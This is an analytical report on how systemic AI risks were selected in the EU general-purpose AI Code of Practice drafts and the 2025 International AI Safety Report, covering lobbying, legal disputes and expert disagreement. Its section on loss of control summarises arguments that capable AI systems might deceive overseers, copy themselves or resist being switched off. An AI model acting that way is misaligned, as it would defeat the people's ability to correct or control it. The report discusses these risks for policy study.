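ACM's committee was still dissatisfied. ACM Europe TPC's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) reported that the drafters had adopted eight of the committee's twelve recommendations, but had not considered this one or made any changes to address it. The claim that nothing had changed was partly wrong, since the entry the paper quoted by name no longer existed. But the second draft still described models that "could greatly accelerate AI research and development" as part of a systemic risk.

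The change makes sense because the main fear about automated research is that development will become too fast for humans to supervise. But faster research could also do harm in other ways, such as by suddenly giving one company a very large lead over its rivals. A signatory could more easily overlook such effects when the only relevant entry is about oversight.

### The selection criteria

The Chairs described their criteria as the "considerations" they had used to create the list. They arranged them under three headings:

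- **The legal definition:** The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact, as the Act requires.
- **The nature of the harm:** The harm can happen faster than people can respond, can set off a cascade of further events, or is very hard to reverse. It may also be asymmetric, meaning that a few people or events can do great damage.
- **Practice:** Major international documents recognise the risk ("coverage"). Providers can assess it meaningfully, or could do so with methods that researchers can reasonably develop ("assessability"). Existing work by companies, scientists or others has shown that at least some aspects can be assessed ("established practice").

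The Chairs did not say how many criteria a risk had to meet or which mattered most. They also did not publish an assessment of each risk, so outsiders could not check how they had reached the list. The December criteria supported a list much like the one in the first draft, so it is hard to know how far the criteria had guided the original choice.

The legal heading omitted the last part of the Act's definition, that a risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The criterion on cascades partly covers this, but a flaw can spread from one model into many products without setting off a chain of events.

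The second draft also made high speed a reason to select a risk, a less obvious change that affected slow harms. The first draft had described speed neutrally, as gradual, sudden or continuously changing, to help companies decide how to assess a risk. It had also noted whether a harm was open or hidden, but the new criteria did not mention this.

None of the criteria addressed CDT Europe's main concern, the strength of the evidence that a risk was real or likely. The Chairs did write that signatories should interpret the list in light of each risk's severity and probability. But they also invoked the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before the science is complete, and said it was particularly important where data are lacking. In response to CDT Europe, they implied that weak evidence alone should not keep a grave danger off the list.

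### Three risks compared

Cyber offence and discrimination were selected risks, while environmental harm was only an additional one. The criteria partly explain the difference.

| Criterion | Cyber offence | Large-scale discrimination | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Mostly: sophisticated attacks need strong models | Doubtful: weaker models are biased too | Weak: it comes mainly from training and running models |
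| Significant impact | Yes | Yes, if many institutions use the model | Possibly, though many models and companies contribute |
| Fast | Yes | Sometimes: one system can make many decisions quickly | No |
| Cascading | Yes, if infrastructure fails | Yes, through products built on the model | Possibly |
| Irreversible | Partly: stolen data cannot be recalled | Partly: a court can overturn a decision but not restore lost years | Often |
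| Asymmetric | Yes: a small group can attack many targets | Partly: one model can affect many people | Mostly not |
| Coverage | Hiroshima Action 1 and the interim Report | Hiroshima Action 1 and the interim Report | The interim Report, but not Hiroshima Action 1 |
| Assessability | Yes: providers can test hacking skills | Partly: results depend on how customers use the model | Partly: providers can measure their own energy use |
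| Established practice | Yes | Yes: there are many studies of bias | Partly: methods for measuring energy use vary |

Cyber offence does well on all the tests. Hugging Face disliked most of the list, but in its later comments on the third draft it called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the required risks.

Discrimination fits the practical criteria well but the legal one less well. It would probably have failed the legal criterion if the Chairs had read "specific" strictly, so its inclusion in December suggests that they read the word loosely or did not expect a risk to meet every criterion.

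Environmental harm is a weaker candidate, mainly because the damage builds up slowly, comes from many sources and has little to do with a model's capabilities. Article 3(65) also doesn't mention the environment, so the harm would have to qualify through its effects on health or society. Measurement is a smaller obstacle. The Code's transparency chapter already asked providers to document their energy consumption, which a company can estimate more directly than its chances of losing control of a model.

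### Do the criteria favour risks that companies already study?

The criterion of established practice explicitly favours risks that someone has already tried to measure. Large developers had the money and the access to their own models to do much of this measuring, and they had concentrated on dangers such as weapons and hacking. By adopting the criterion, the Chairs strengthened Hugging Face's complaint. A company might even have an incentive not to develop tests for an awkward risk, because the lack of tests would help keep that risk off the list.

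But the wording is broader than the complaint suggests. Work by "the scientific community or other entities" counts as much as work by providers, and it need only show that aspects of a risk can be assessed. Bias easily meets this standard because of academic research, and most well-known risks would too. Even loss of control would qualify, since researchers can at least test whether a model deceives its overseers. The criterion is hardest to meet for risks that nobody has studied.

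Assessability gives companies a stronger argument because they can use it against risks that depend on how other firms use a model. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper, proposed that the Code cover only practices that providers could carry out "exclusively at the model layer", without looking at the products built on the model.

A group of model providers made a similar argument about discrimination in its *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to a federal ministry on 25 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in Germany's public register of lobbying. The companies wanted discrimination taken off the main list, arguing that it was not specific to high-impact capabilities and was "especially difficult to measure at the model layer".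 They added that the Chairs had raised that possibility in their feedback form. The Chairs removed discrimination from the required risks in the next draft.

The second draft only partly supported the companies. The Chairs had written that providers can often assess a risk best by considering how a model might work inside a larger system. They had also accepted that a provider might be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. By that standard, providers could still assess discrimination, since a provider can compare how its model treats similar job applicants even if it can't control what employers do with the results.

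Practical criteria are useful because a company that has to assess something it cannot measure will probably produce paperwork without improving safety, and the AI Office would struggle to tell a careful assessment from a careless one. Selected risks also compete for the same staff and computing power, so each addition leaves less for the others. Publishing the criteria, even without weights, gave participants something specific to argue about, and signatories could use them to look for risks that the Chairs had missed. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, called the second draft a "significant improvement" that addressed key feedback, but still found some of the language ambiguous.

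### How the lists cite one another

The Chairs named four documents as examples under the coverage criterion: the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the interim International AI Safety Report, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper on future AI risks and benefits. These were not four independent judgements, although together they look like broad international agreement.

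The EU had helped to negotiate the Hiroshima Code, so when the Chairs cited it as outside recognition of a risk, they were partly citing the EU's own earlier position. The interim Report was not fully independent either, because Bengio and at least three other leaders of the drafting had worked on it. The OECD had contributed a report to the Hiroshima process and was an observer during the drafting of the Code.

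The circularity is limited because the Hiroshima Code and the interim Report both came out before drafting of the EU Code began, so neither could have borrowed from it. The Act also required the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and the Chairs could have been criticised for ignoring the main ones. Circularity is a greater danger with later documents. If a future report cites the EU list as new evidence that experts agree, and the EU then cites that report when it updates the Code, a risk could gain authority without anyone learning more about it.

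Coverage was also not enough to put a risk on the list. The interim Report's thirteen entries included jobs, the environment, privacy and copyright, but none of these four became a selected risk. The Chairs required a risk to be "sufficiently recognised" but did not say how much recognition was enough. Recognition also does not mean strong evidence, since the interim Report had found bias far better documented than AI-assisted biological weapons.

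After discrimination lost its place on the list, critics of the Code cited the same documents for the opposite purpose. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed to the international approaches in recital 110, which cover bias and privacy. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) quoted the first full edition of the safety report, which described biased outputs, privacy violations, CSAM and NCII as "already well established" harms.

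### The AI Office's doubts about where the list belonged

In the second draft, the AI Office placed its own note above the list. The Office pointed out that all providers have to follow the same legal definition of systemic risk, whether or not they sign the Code. It added that some of the criteria and the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines".

This would have moved control of the list from the independent experts who wrote the Code to the officials who would write the guidelines. It might also have made the rules more consistent, because guidelines on the definition would also address companies that refused to sign the Code. Theodoros Karathanasis of the University of Grenoble's AI regulation group worried that providers would exploit unclear terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", according to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic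 Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. A company could concede that a danger was serious but deny that it was systemic. Official guidelines could have given every provider less room to argue this.

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, codes of practice should help identify the types of systemic risk, and participants had joined the drafting partly to influence which types were listed. They had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft, over the holidays. According to the European Commission's timetable, the working groups met only in the week of the deadline. The list ultimately stayed in the Code, which only signatories promise to follow.

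## Disagreement in the first full International AI Safety Report, January 2025

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, two weeks after comments closed on the EU Code's second draft. The EU's drafters had to keep their list short because companies would have to assess its main entries. Yoshua Bengio and his writers only had to describe risks, so they could cover thirteen without ranking them. But the contributors disagreed, sometimes completely, about how serious some of these risks were.

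Bengio names 96 contributors, a number the UK government rounded up to 100. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a statement from Bengio's institute, Mila, wrongly says that countries and international organisations nominated all 96, when they nominated only the Expert Advisory Panel.

Some people who joined after the interim edition of May 2024 held strong and opposing views. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, became a senior adviser. So did Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a book with Arvind Narayanan about exaggerated claims for AI, joined the writers.

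### The thirteen risks

The report is 298 pages long, according to GRIP's trade-press summary, *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The chapter on risks takes up about a third of it. The page counts below are approximate and come from the table of contents.

| Category | Risk | Pages | The writers' view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | 5 | Many reported incidents, but no reliable statistics |
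| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | 5 | AI makes persuasive content easier to produce; little evidence on how well it works |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | 7 | Systems can do low- and medium-complexity tasks; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | Some ability to help; much of the relevant research is classified |
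| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | 4 | Known cases of harm, but unclear how widespread |
| Malfunctions | Bias | 8 | Well documented, with subtler forms coming to light |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | 10 | Beyond current systems; experts disagree about future ones |
| Systemic | Labour market | 9 | AI can do tasks in many jobs; the net effect on employment is disputed |
| Systemic | Global divide in AI research and development | 4 | American developers made 56% of notable models in 2023 |
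| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | A few companies dominate; one flaw could hit many sectors at once |
| Systemic | Environment | 11 | Use of energy, water and raw materials is growing rapidly |
| Systemic | Privacy | 5 | Models can leak personal data; no evidence of widespread violations |
| Systemic | Copyright | 5 | The law is uncertain, and companies disclose less about their data |

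The report gave bias, privacy, the environment, jobs and market concentration a section each, and the environment section was the longest. The EU's drafters had put privacy and the environment on their secondary list in December.

The thirteen entries were the same as in the interim edition, apart from some new names. "Dual use science", for example, became "biological and chemical attacks", which is narrower than the EU's CBRN category because it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

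Since May, the evidence had changed more than the list of risks. The earlier studies on biological weapons had been inconclusive, but by January the writers could cite experiments in which a model sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than experts with internet access did. Researchers had also built systems that could find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own.

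The section on systemic risks opens with a note that the AI Act uses the term differently. Bengio and his co-authors used it for social harms "beyond the capabilities of individual models", while the Act's definition depends on those capabilities.

Pouget and colleagues had criticised the interim edition's narrow scope, but the full edition kept its main exclusions. It did not cover the risks of narrow AI or military uses such as autonomous weapons. The writers also did not assess AI's benefits or consider how regulation might affect the speed of development.

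The report did not apply its exclusion of narrow AI strictly. Its section on bias cites facial recognition, predictions of reoffending and healthcare tools, and its section on jobs discusses software that monitors warehouse and call-centre workers. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), focused on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems.

### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a future scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Experts agreed that existing systems could not do this, but they disagreed about how likely it was within the next several years. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

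The report also separated the question of whether a system would have the ability to undermine human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers or copying itself, from the question of whether it would use that ability. On the first question, it said that if AI progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out such abilities within several years, but otherwise they were unlikely to appear that soon. A pessimist and a sceptic could both accept this, because it does not predict how rapid progress will be.

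On the second part, they gave arguments for concern and the weaknesses of those arguments. Some mathematical models suggest that a capable system with almost any goal would resist its overseers, since they might switch it off before it reached the goal. But some key models wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. Many also rely on the idea that an AI system has "goals", which researchers understand poorly and cannot observe directly.

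The interim edition attributed concern about loss of control to "a subset of researchers" and warned that expert opinion could offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". The January edition replaces that attribution with the three positions. This is fairer to people who expect loss of control, because "a subset" made them sound like a small group, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

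### The pace of progress

Almost every other risk depended on how quickly AI would improve. The report's main finding was that advances in the coming months and years "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". Hardly anyone could object to this, but it gives policymakers little to plan with. The report also said that experts "variously support the possibility" of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, but one expert could consider all three possible. The interim edition was more specific, reporting that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome.

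The report was much more precise about the resources going into AI. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, by the end of 2026 some models would use roughly 100 times as much as the largest models of 2023, and by 2030 they would use 10,000 times as much. The report described this growth as probably feasible, though shortages of data, chips, money or electricity could hinder it.

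Experts disagreed about what the extra computing power would achieve. Some expected it to produce systems that matched humans at most cognitive tasks, since it had already overcome many limits of earlier models. Others replied that models partly memorise answers and lack common sense or an understanding of cause and effect. One experiment supported both sides. AI agents did better than expert engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight hours or more.

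Readers could also interpret the same chart differently. One in the International AI Safety Report shows that models predict the next word more accurately as developers use more computing power. Knott, an academic in New Zealand, noted in the slides *2025 AI Safety Report* that the report "surfaces disagreement" about future progress, but added that there were "clearly diminishing returns" to using more computing power.

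Bengio gave a firmer opinion in his own name, in a note about OpenAI's o3 model that he added after the writing had ended. He took o3's test results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He also admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had thought was out of reach until recently. Footnotes to several passages on the pace of progress direct readers to this note, so his opinion appears alongside the range the contributors agreed on.

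### Effects on jobs

The International AI Safety Report cited an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others did not expect a sudden change soon. The estimate did not favour either view, because "affect" could mean helping workers or replacing them. According to the report, the economists disagreed largely about how fast AI would improve, how much work it could automate and how quickly automation would spread through the economy.

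The early evidence was mixed. One study found that the release of ChatGPT cut the monthly earnings of writers on an online labour platform by 5.2% within four months. But in a survey of firms that used AI, 27% said it had replaced some workers' tasks and only 5% reported any change in employment. More than half of those changes were increases.

As with the pace of progress, the interim edition had shown more clearly how opinion was divided. In May, it reported that economists considered a dramatic fall in demand for labour "relatively fringe", and that "many" economists expected modest economic effects over the next decade while "some" expected substantial ones. The January report called predictions of a lasting fall in wages or employment "controversial", and contrasted "some economists" with "others". It still said that many economists expected new jobs and growing demand elsewhere to offset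 the losses, at least partly.

The International AI Safety Report treated some risks as established, including the concrete harm that biased AI systems cause. The disagreement it reported about bias was mostly over remedies, such as whether making a system fairer has to make it less accurate.

They also found "high-level consensus" on how to assess open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers agreed that the right measure was "marginal" risk, meaning how much releasing such a model adds to the danger from existing alternatives.

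### What Ireland objected to

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, was the only one to record a dissent in the interim edition. The full edition's table of contents has no section for differing views. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), published the day after the launch, Seoighe said that Irish experts had been particularly vocal about human rights and had objected to earlier drafts. He added that "the team in the UK" had dealt with this in later versions.

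The January edition pays more attention to rights. It describes harmful fake content as a threat to "universal human rights", and its section on jobs cites the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the interim section on jobs had not mentioned. But Seoighe had made a more specific written request in May, for coverage of human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system. In the interview, he described the aim more modestly as making sure there was "a reference to the impact on the individuals".

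His other requests had mixed results. He had asked for more on education and regulation, but education still did not get a section and the writers still declined to discuss regulation. By January he seemed comfortable with this. Before the interim edition came out, he had promised "broad" guidance for policymakers on future regulation, according to Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, but he now stressed that the Report was not a policy document.

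Seoighe had also complained that the interim edition made the future look bleak whatever anyone did. The January report acknowledged that uncertainty about AI can lead to fatalism, and insisted that "choices made by people determine its future". This may have been a response to his complaint, but the report did not say so.

Seoighe described his role as connecting Irish academics to the project. One of them, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, became a contributor. Seoighe said she had joined the core writing group, but she appears in the published list as a senior adviser. His account shows that the UK government exaggerated when it claimed "no industry or government influence over the content". At least one government's nominee asked for a change and was satisfied with the result, although governments did not control the text.

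### Should the writers have taken a poll?

The January edition reports that experts disagree, but usually not how many hold each view. The three views on loss of control could have equal support, or nearly everyone could hold the same one. Bengio and the writers did not poll the contributors, and used words such as "some" and "many" instead of numbers. An official can therefore quote whichever position is convenient and truthfully say that experts hold it.

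Computer Weekly had presented the interim edition as evidence of disagreement, while a post on the forum LessWrong had treated it as the closest thing to an expert consensus that anyone could expect for now.

A poll of the 96 contributors would have been poor evidence of what experts in general believe. Governments chose some of them and Bengio chose the others, so the result would have depended heavily on those choices. Many were also specialists who would have had no special authority on some of the questions, such as a copyright researcher asked about biological weapons.

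There is also a case for focusing on what could happen and how strong the evidence is, because a government can prepare for a scenario without knowing how many experts expect it. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser, later said the aim was to provide a "ground truth" based on evidence-informed scenarios, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Bengio told TIME in 2026 that opinion and theory had driven the debate when the governments commissioned the first report, and that the discussion had since become "much more mature".

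A survey of the wider field would have been more useful than a poll of contributors, and Schuett and colleagues had shown that one was practical with their survey on risk thresholds in the autumn of 2024. The writers had good reasons not to count votes among themselves, but less reason to remove what they had indicated in May about the balance of opinion.

### Did minority views get too much space?

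The UK government had described the interim edition's approach as "deliberately inclusive of different views and perspectives". The drawback is that a view few experts hold may get as much space as a common one. Readers who consider loss of control far-fetched could object that it got ten pages, while bias got eight and reliability got four, though both already cause harm. Those who fear human extinction could object that the writers gave equal weight to people who dismiss the danger.

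The page counts only partly support the first objection. Cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control together take up about 26 pages, compared with about 39 for the six systemic risks.

Bengio and his co-writers also explained why uncertain dangers deserved attention. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. They pointed out that students' use of AI to cheat had gone from negligible to widespread within a year. A disputed risk may need more explanation than an established one, because readers must weigh arguments as well as data.

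The change in how the report describes one public statement is harder to defend. Both editions cite the statement, in which several hundred researchers called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". In May, the writers noted that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control. In January, they replaced this caveat with the claim that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. That is probably true of many signatories, but it makes the statement look like clearer support for fears about loss of control than it is.

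Bengio had the final say over the text, and his concern about catastrophic risks was well known. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that love for his children had made him go against his previous beliefs and start working on how to handle the dangers. The section on loss of control nevertheless contains substantial arguments against his concerns. For example, the writers pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. They also acknowledged that researchers had described the route from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

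The report was more definite about existing harms. It listed scams, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations as "already well established". Critics of the EU Code quoted this passage that spring.

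## The dispute over removing discrimination from the EU list, spring 2025

On 11 March 2025, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs released a third draft of the EU Code, which cut the list of required risks from five to four. They moved large-scale discrimination to a secondary list, so a company would have to assess it only after deciding that it was a systemic risk of its model. Before comments closed on 30 March, a coalition of civil society groups and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act had both protested to the Commission.

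### What changed in the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four selected risks, which are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A separate appendix lists other risks "for potential consideration".

| Risk | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Selected | Selected |
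| CBRN | Selected | Selected |
| Loss of control | Selected, as "loss of human oversight" | Selected, under its original name |
| Manipulation | Selected, with election interference as an example | Selected, without that example |
| Discrimination | Selected, if large-scale and illegal | For potential consideration |
| Privacy, CSAM and NCII | Additional | For potential consideration |
| Environment | Additional | For potential consideration |
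| Democratic processes | Part of the entry on manipulation | For potential consideration |

The change removed protections for elections as well as minorities. According to Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, the first draft required companies to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, the second still mentioned election interference, and the third left democratic processes to the secondary list. The March entry on manipulation covers getting people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", with significant harm on a large scale. Voting is a decision, so swaying an election might still count, but a campaign that slowly eroded trust in journalism probably wouldn't.

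The Chairs also made "risk tiers" compulsory only for the four selected risks. A tier is a measurable level of danger, and a company had to define at least one tier it considered unacceptable for each selected risk. The Chairs gave the example of a model that can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state agency, at no greater cost than human experts. They said tiers might not suit other risks. A company that chose to assess discrimination would still need some criteria for how much was acceptable, but would not have to set a tier. CDT valued the tiers because they effectively made companies draw red lines, and it wanted the same safeguard for fundamental rights.

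Critics called the secondary list voluntary, and it nearly was. The draft's rule on selecting risks stated that signatories "shall" also select any other systemic risk that they could reasonably foresee from their model, provided that it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the company decided whether its model met these conditions, and the Chairs described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A company had to record its selection in a report to the AI Office. CDT pointed out that outside assessors would be of little help, because they had to examine only the risks that the company had already selected.

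The draft still addressed discrimination. It kept "discriminatory bias" on the list of tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, and its entry on manipulation covered exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race. Signatories also had to report, normally within 15 days, serious incidents in which a model led to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a company might have had to report discrimination that it was not required to test for.

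### The drafters' reasons

The Chairs explained their changes in short notes placed throughout the draft. They wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also stressed that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but said that other laws addressed them better. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies. Put in order, the argument is:

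1. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. Weaker models also discriminate, leak personal data and produce abusive images, so these harms are not specific to those capabilities.
3. Other laws deal with these harms better.
4. The Code should therefore not require every signatory to assess them.

The Chairs' argument depends on the claim about weaker models, which they left implicit. A group of model providers had already made the same point about discrimination in the position paper that Google's German subsidiary sent to a ministry in February.

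The third draft also dropped the practical criteria that the Chairs had published in December, such as whether major international documents recognise a risk and whether anyone has shown how to assess it. The Chairs explained that these considerations might change over time or vary between companies. Discrimination fit the practical criteria well but the legal one poorly, so dropping the practical criteria greatly weakened the case for listing it.

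Some of the Chairs' reasons were about flexibility and convenience. They did not want to lock in "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" while so much was uncertain, and they recommended a review every two years. According to the joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they wrote in an explainer published with the draft that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The letter's signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the explainer was meant to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Making compliance easy is a reasonable aim for a voluntary code, but it is not evidence that a risk falls outside the law.

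### Whether a wide reach is enough

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* that they considered the new hierarchy of risks contrary to the law. The signatories included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council. The others were current and former members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens.

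The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused the question of whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, which can depend on its capabilities or reach, with the question of which risks its provider must then assess. They said that once a model is in the category, its provider must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including those to fundamental rights. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which covers platforms because of their size and then requires them to examine a broad set of harms. CDT objected on similar grounds to what it called a "two-stage approach", in which a model must pass one test to be covered and each risk must then pass another.

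The wording of Article 3(65) favours the drafters on this point. Reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators' letter quoted the definition's list of protected interests but not this requirement, which had caused the dispute. The requirement was already in the compromise that Artigas's own presidency circulated in November 2023.

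But the lawmakers added fundamental rights to the same definition about a week later, presumably because they thought some harms to rights would qualify. The drafters could answer that some still did, since manipulation was on the list and a company had to select other risks that met the test. But they could not easily show that discrimination would never meet it.

The strict reading, which tests whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities, fits awkwardly with a law that also treats a model's reach as a reason to regulate it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues used the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 with too little computing power for the law to presume that the model posed systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds, including its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the Code, it would have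 to assess the danger of biological weapons, yet it could decide that bias and privacy violations, the harms ordinary users would be most likely to meet, were not specific to advanced capabilities. The example is imperfect, because the writers also described R1 as just as powerful as some of the most advanced models, so the Commission might have designated it for its capabilities anyway.

The negotiators also raised a constitutional objection. They cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislature can settle the essential rules in a law, and concluded that a code of practice could not narrow the Act. The drafters could point to their preamble, in which signatories acknowledge that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" them of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code therefore left the Act legally unchanged. But the Commission was going to judge signatories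 mainly by whether they followed the Code, so a company had much less reason to worry about a risk that the Code did not require it to assess.

### What recital 110 and the international texts prove

Recital 110, which lawmakers adapted largely from the G7's Hiroshima code, lists "harmful bias and discrimination" among the risks that models may pose. It is good evidence of what the lawmakers had in mind. CDT relied on it, as did Lazaro Cabrera and two colleagues, one of whom, Laura Caroli, had worked on the text.

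But a recital cannot remove a condition contained in the article. The drafters could also say that the recital describes how models "can" give rise to discrimination, which does not oblige every provider of an advanced model to test for it. However, they took international approaches seriously when these supported the other entries. The recital lists cyber offence and CBRN alongside bias and does not rank them above it.

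CDT also compared the Code with technical standards. The Act allows the Commission to write its own rules if the standards bodies fail to address fundamental rights well enough. CDT found it "perplexing" that such a failure could disqualify a standard but not a code. The comparison is fair, but it is a stronger argument for addressing rights adequately in the Code as a whole than for including them on any particular list.

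CDT's argument was weaker when it cited the first full International AI Safety Report, which it said "explicitly recognises as systemic risks privacy and environmental risks". The Report did list both as systemic risks, but it used "systemic" in its own sense, so the listing can't show that the harms meet the Act's test. CDT also wrote that the third draft had omitted the environment altogether, but the Chairs had listed it among the other risks to society.

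### Bias that grows with scale

CDT answered the drafters most directly by arguing that some discrimination does depend on advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who used the dialect. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also cited research in which advanced models still discriminated, but more covertly.

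This seriously challenges the assumption that bias is a flaw of early models that will disappear in later ones. Covert prejudice may also be harder for an employer to notice than a crude slur. But CDT's evidence covered only one dialect, and smaller models may also cause a harm that gets worse with scale, so the harm would still fail a strict reading of "specific".

The drafters did not read the word so strictly elsewhere. Their entry on CBRN includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want weapons, which is a matter of degree, because weaker models and ordinary internet searches can also give some help. For cyber offence, they dealt with the same difficulty by limiting the entry to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which leaves out the simple scams that a weak model could write. They could have treated discrimination the same way, with a narrow entry on bias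 that increases with capability or becomes harder to detect. This would have fitted their reading of the law better than the December version, which had no such limit.

Manipulation stayed on the list, although Hugging Face saw no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. If Hugging Face was right, manipulation was not clearly specific to advanced capabilities either.

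### Whether other laws would fill the gap

CDT reviewed the laws the Chairs had named and argued that each would miss many of the models the Code was meant to cover.

| Law | Whom the relevant duties bind | Gap identified by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules on AI systems | Mainly firms that build or use high-risk systems | Many products built on advanced models are not high-risk, and a firm cannot redesign a model it buys |
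| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether a model falls under the law |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A model's developer has these duties only if it also runs such a service |
| Digital Markets Act | Companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" | It contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights |

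The last row is the most damaging, because it is hard to see how a competition law with no such duty could address discrimination better than the Code. The GDPR is a more plausible substitute for the Code on privacy, but CDT noted that data protection authorities were still working out how to apply it to models. Their joint board had issued an opinion in 2024 that left many safeguards to providers' judgement, and CDT thought the Code could have made those safeguards more uniform.

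The drafters' best argument was that the rules on AI systems were better suited to dealing with discrimination. Whether a model's bias harms a job applicant depends on what the employer asks it to do, what other information the employer uses and whether a person checks the result. The employer and the maker of the hiring software can see these things, while the developer of the underlying model usually can't. The Act already treats recruitment tools as high-risk, and testing the finished tool may well reveal more than a general test of the model.

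Downstream firms can only act on what they know, however. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* complained that the draft would not give them information about a model's architecture or how its developer managed the training data. The institute, a German non-profit organisation, was speaking for European start-ups and small companies, which would have to manage the risks of models that they had not built. It called the new hierarchy an "unacceptable deviation" from what lawmakers expected. (It also described the four selected risks as "existential", a poor label for a list that included large-scale fraud.)

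The draft was also somewhat inconsistent. The Chairs had asked developers to consider foreseeable products when evaluating their models, and suggested consulting communities about the effects on vulnerable groups. If developers can do this for manipulation, it is not obvious why the distance between model and product should excuse them from doing it for discrimination. *Civil society's urgent warning* argued that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks even if someone else must assess them too. Laws against hacking and weapons also exist, but nobody proposed dropping those risks from the Code for that reason.

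Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argued that the developer is often the only party able to prevent the harm from sexual images of children at its source. Researchers had found such images in LAION-5B, a large collection of images for training AI, because it was open to inspection. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check it. This is a strong reason to place duties on developers, but a weaker reason to place them in the Code's safety chapter. The Chairs expected that chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies at a time, and people can make these images with much less capable models from other developers. A rule on training data for all providers would have covered more of the problem.

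The objections weakened the claim about other laws more than the reading of Article 3(65). The definition does not say that a risk stops being systemic when another law covers it. The drafters needed the claim about other laws only to reassure people that nothing important would be left uncovered, and CDT showed that quite a lot could be.

### The range of objections

*Civil society's urgent warning* went to Virkkunen within days of the negotiators' letter. Its 16 signatories included the children's rights group 5Rights, CDT, ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society. They wanted the main list to include CSAM, NCII and risks to fundamental rights. They also disputed that such harms are impractical to identify, pointing out that the engineering consortium MLCommons had already published a taxonomy of hazards for general-purpose models.

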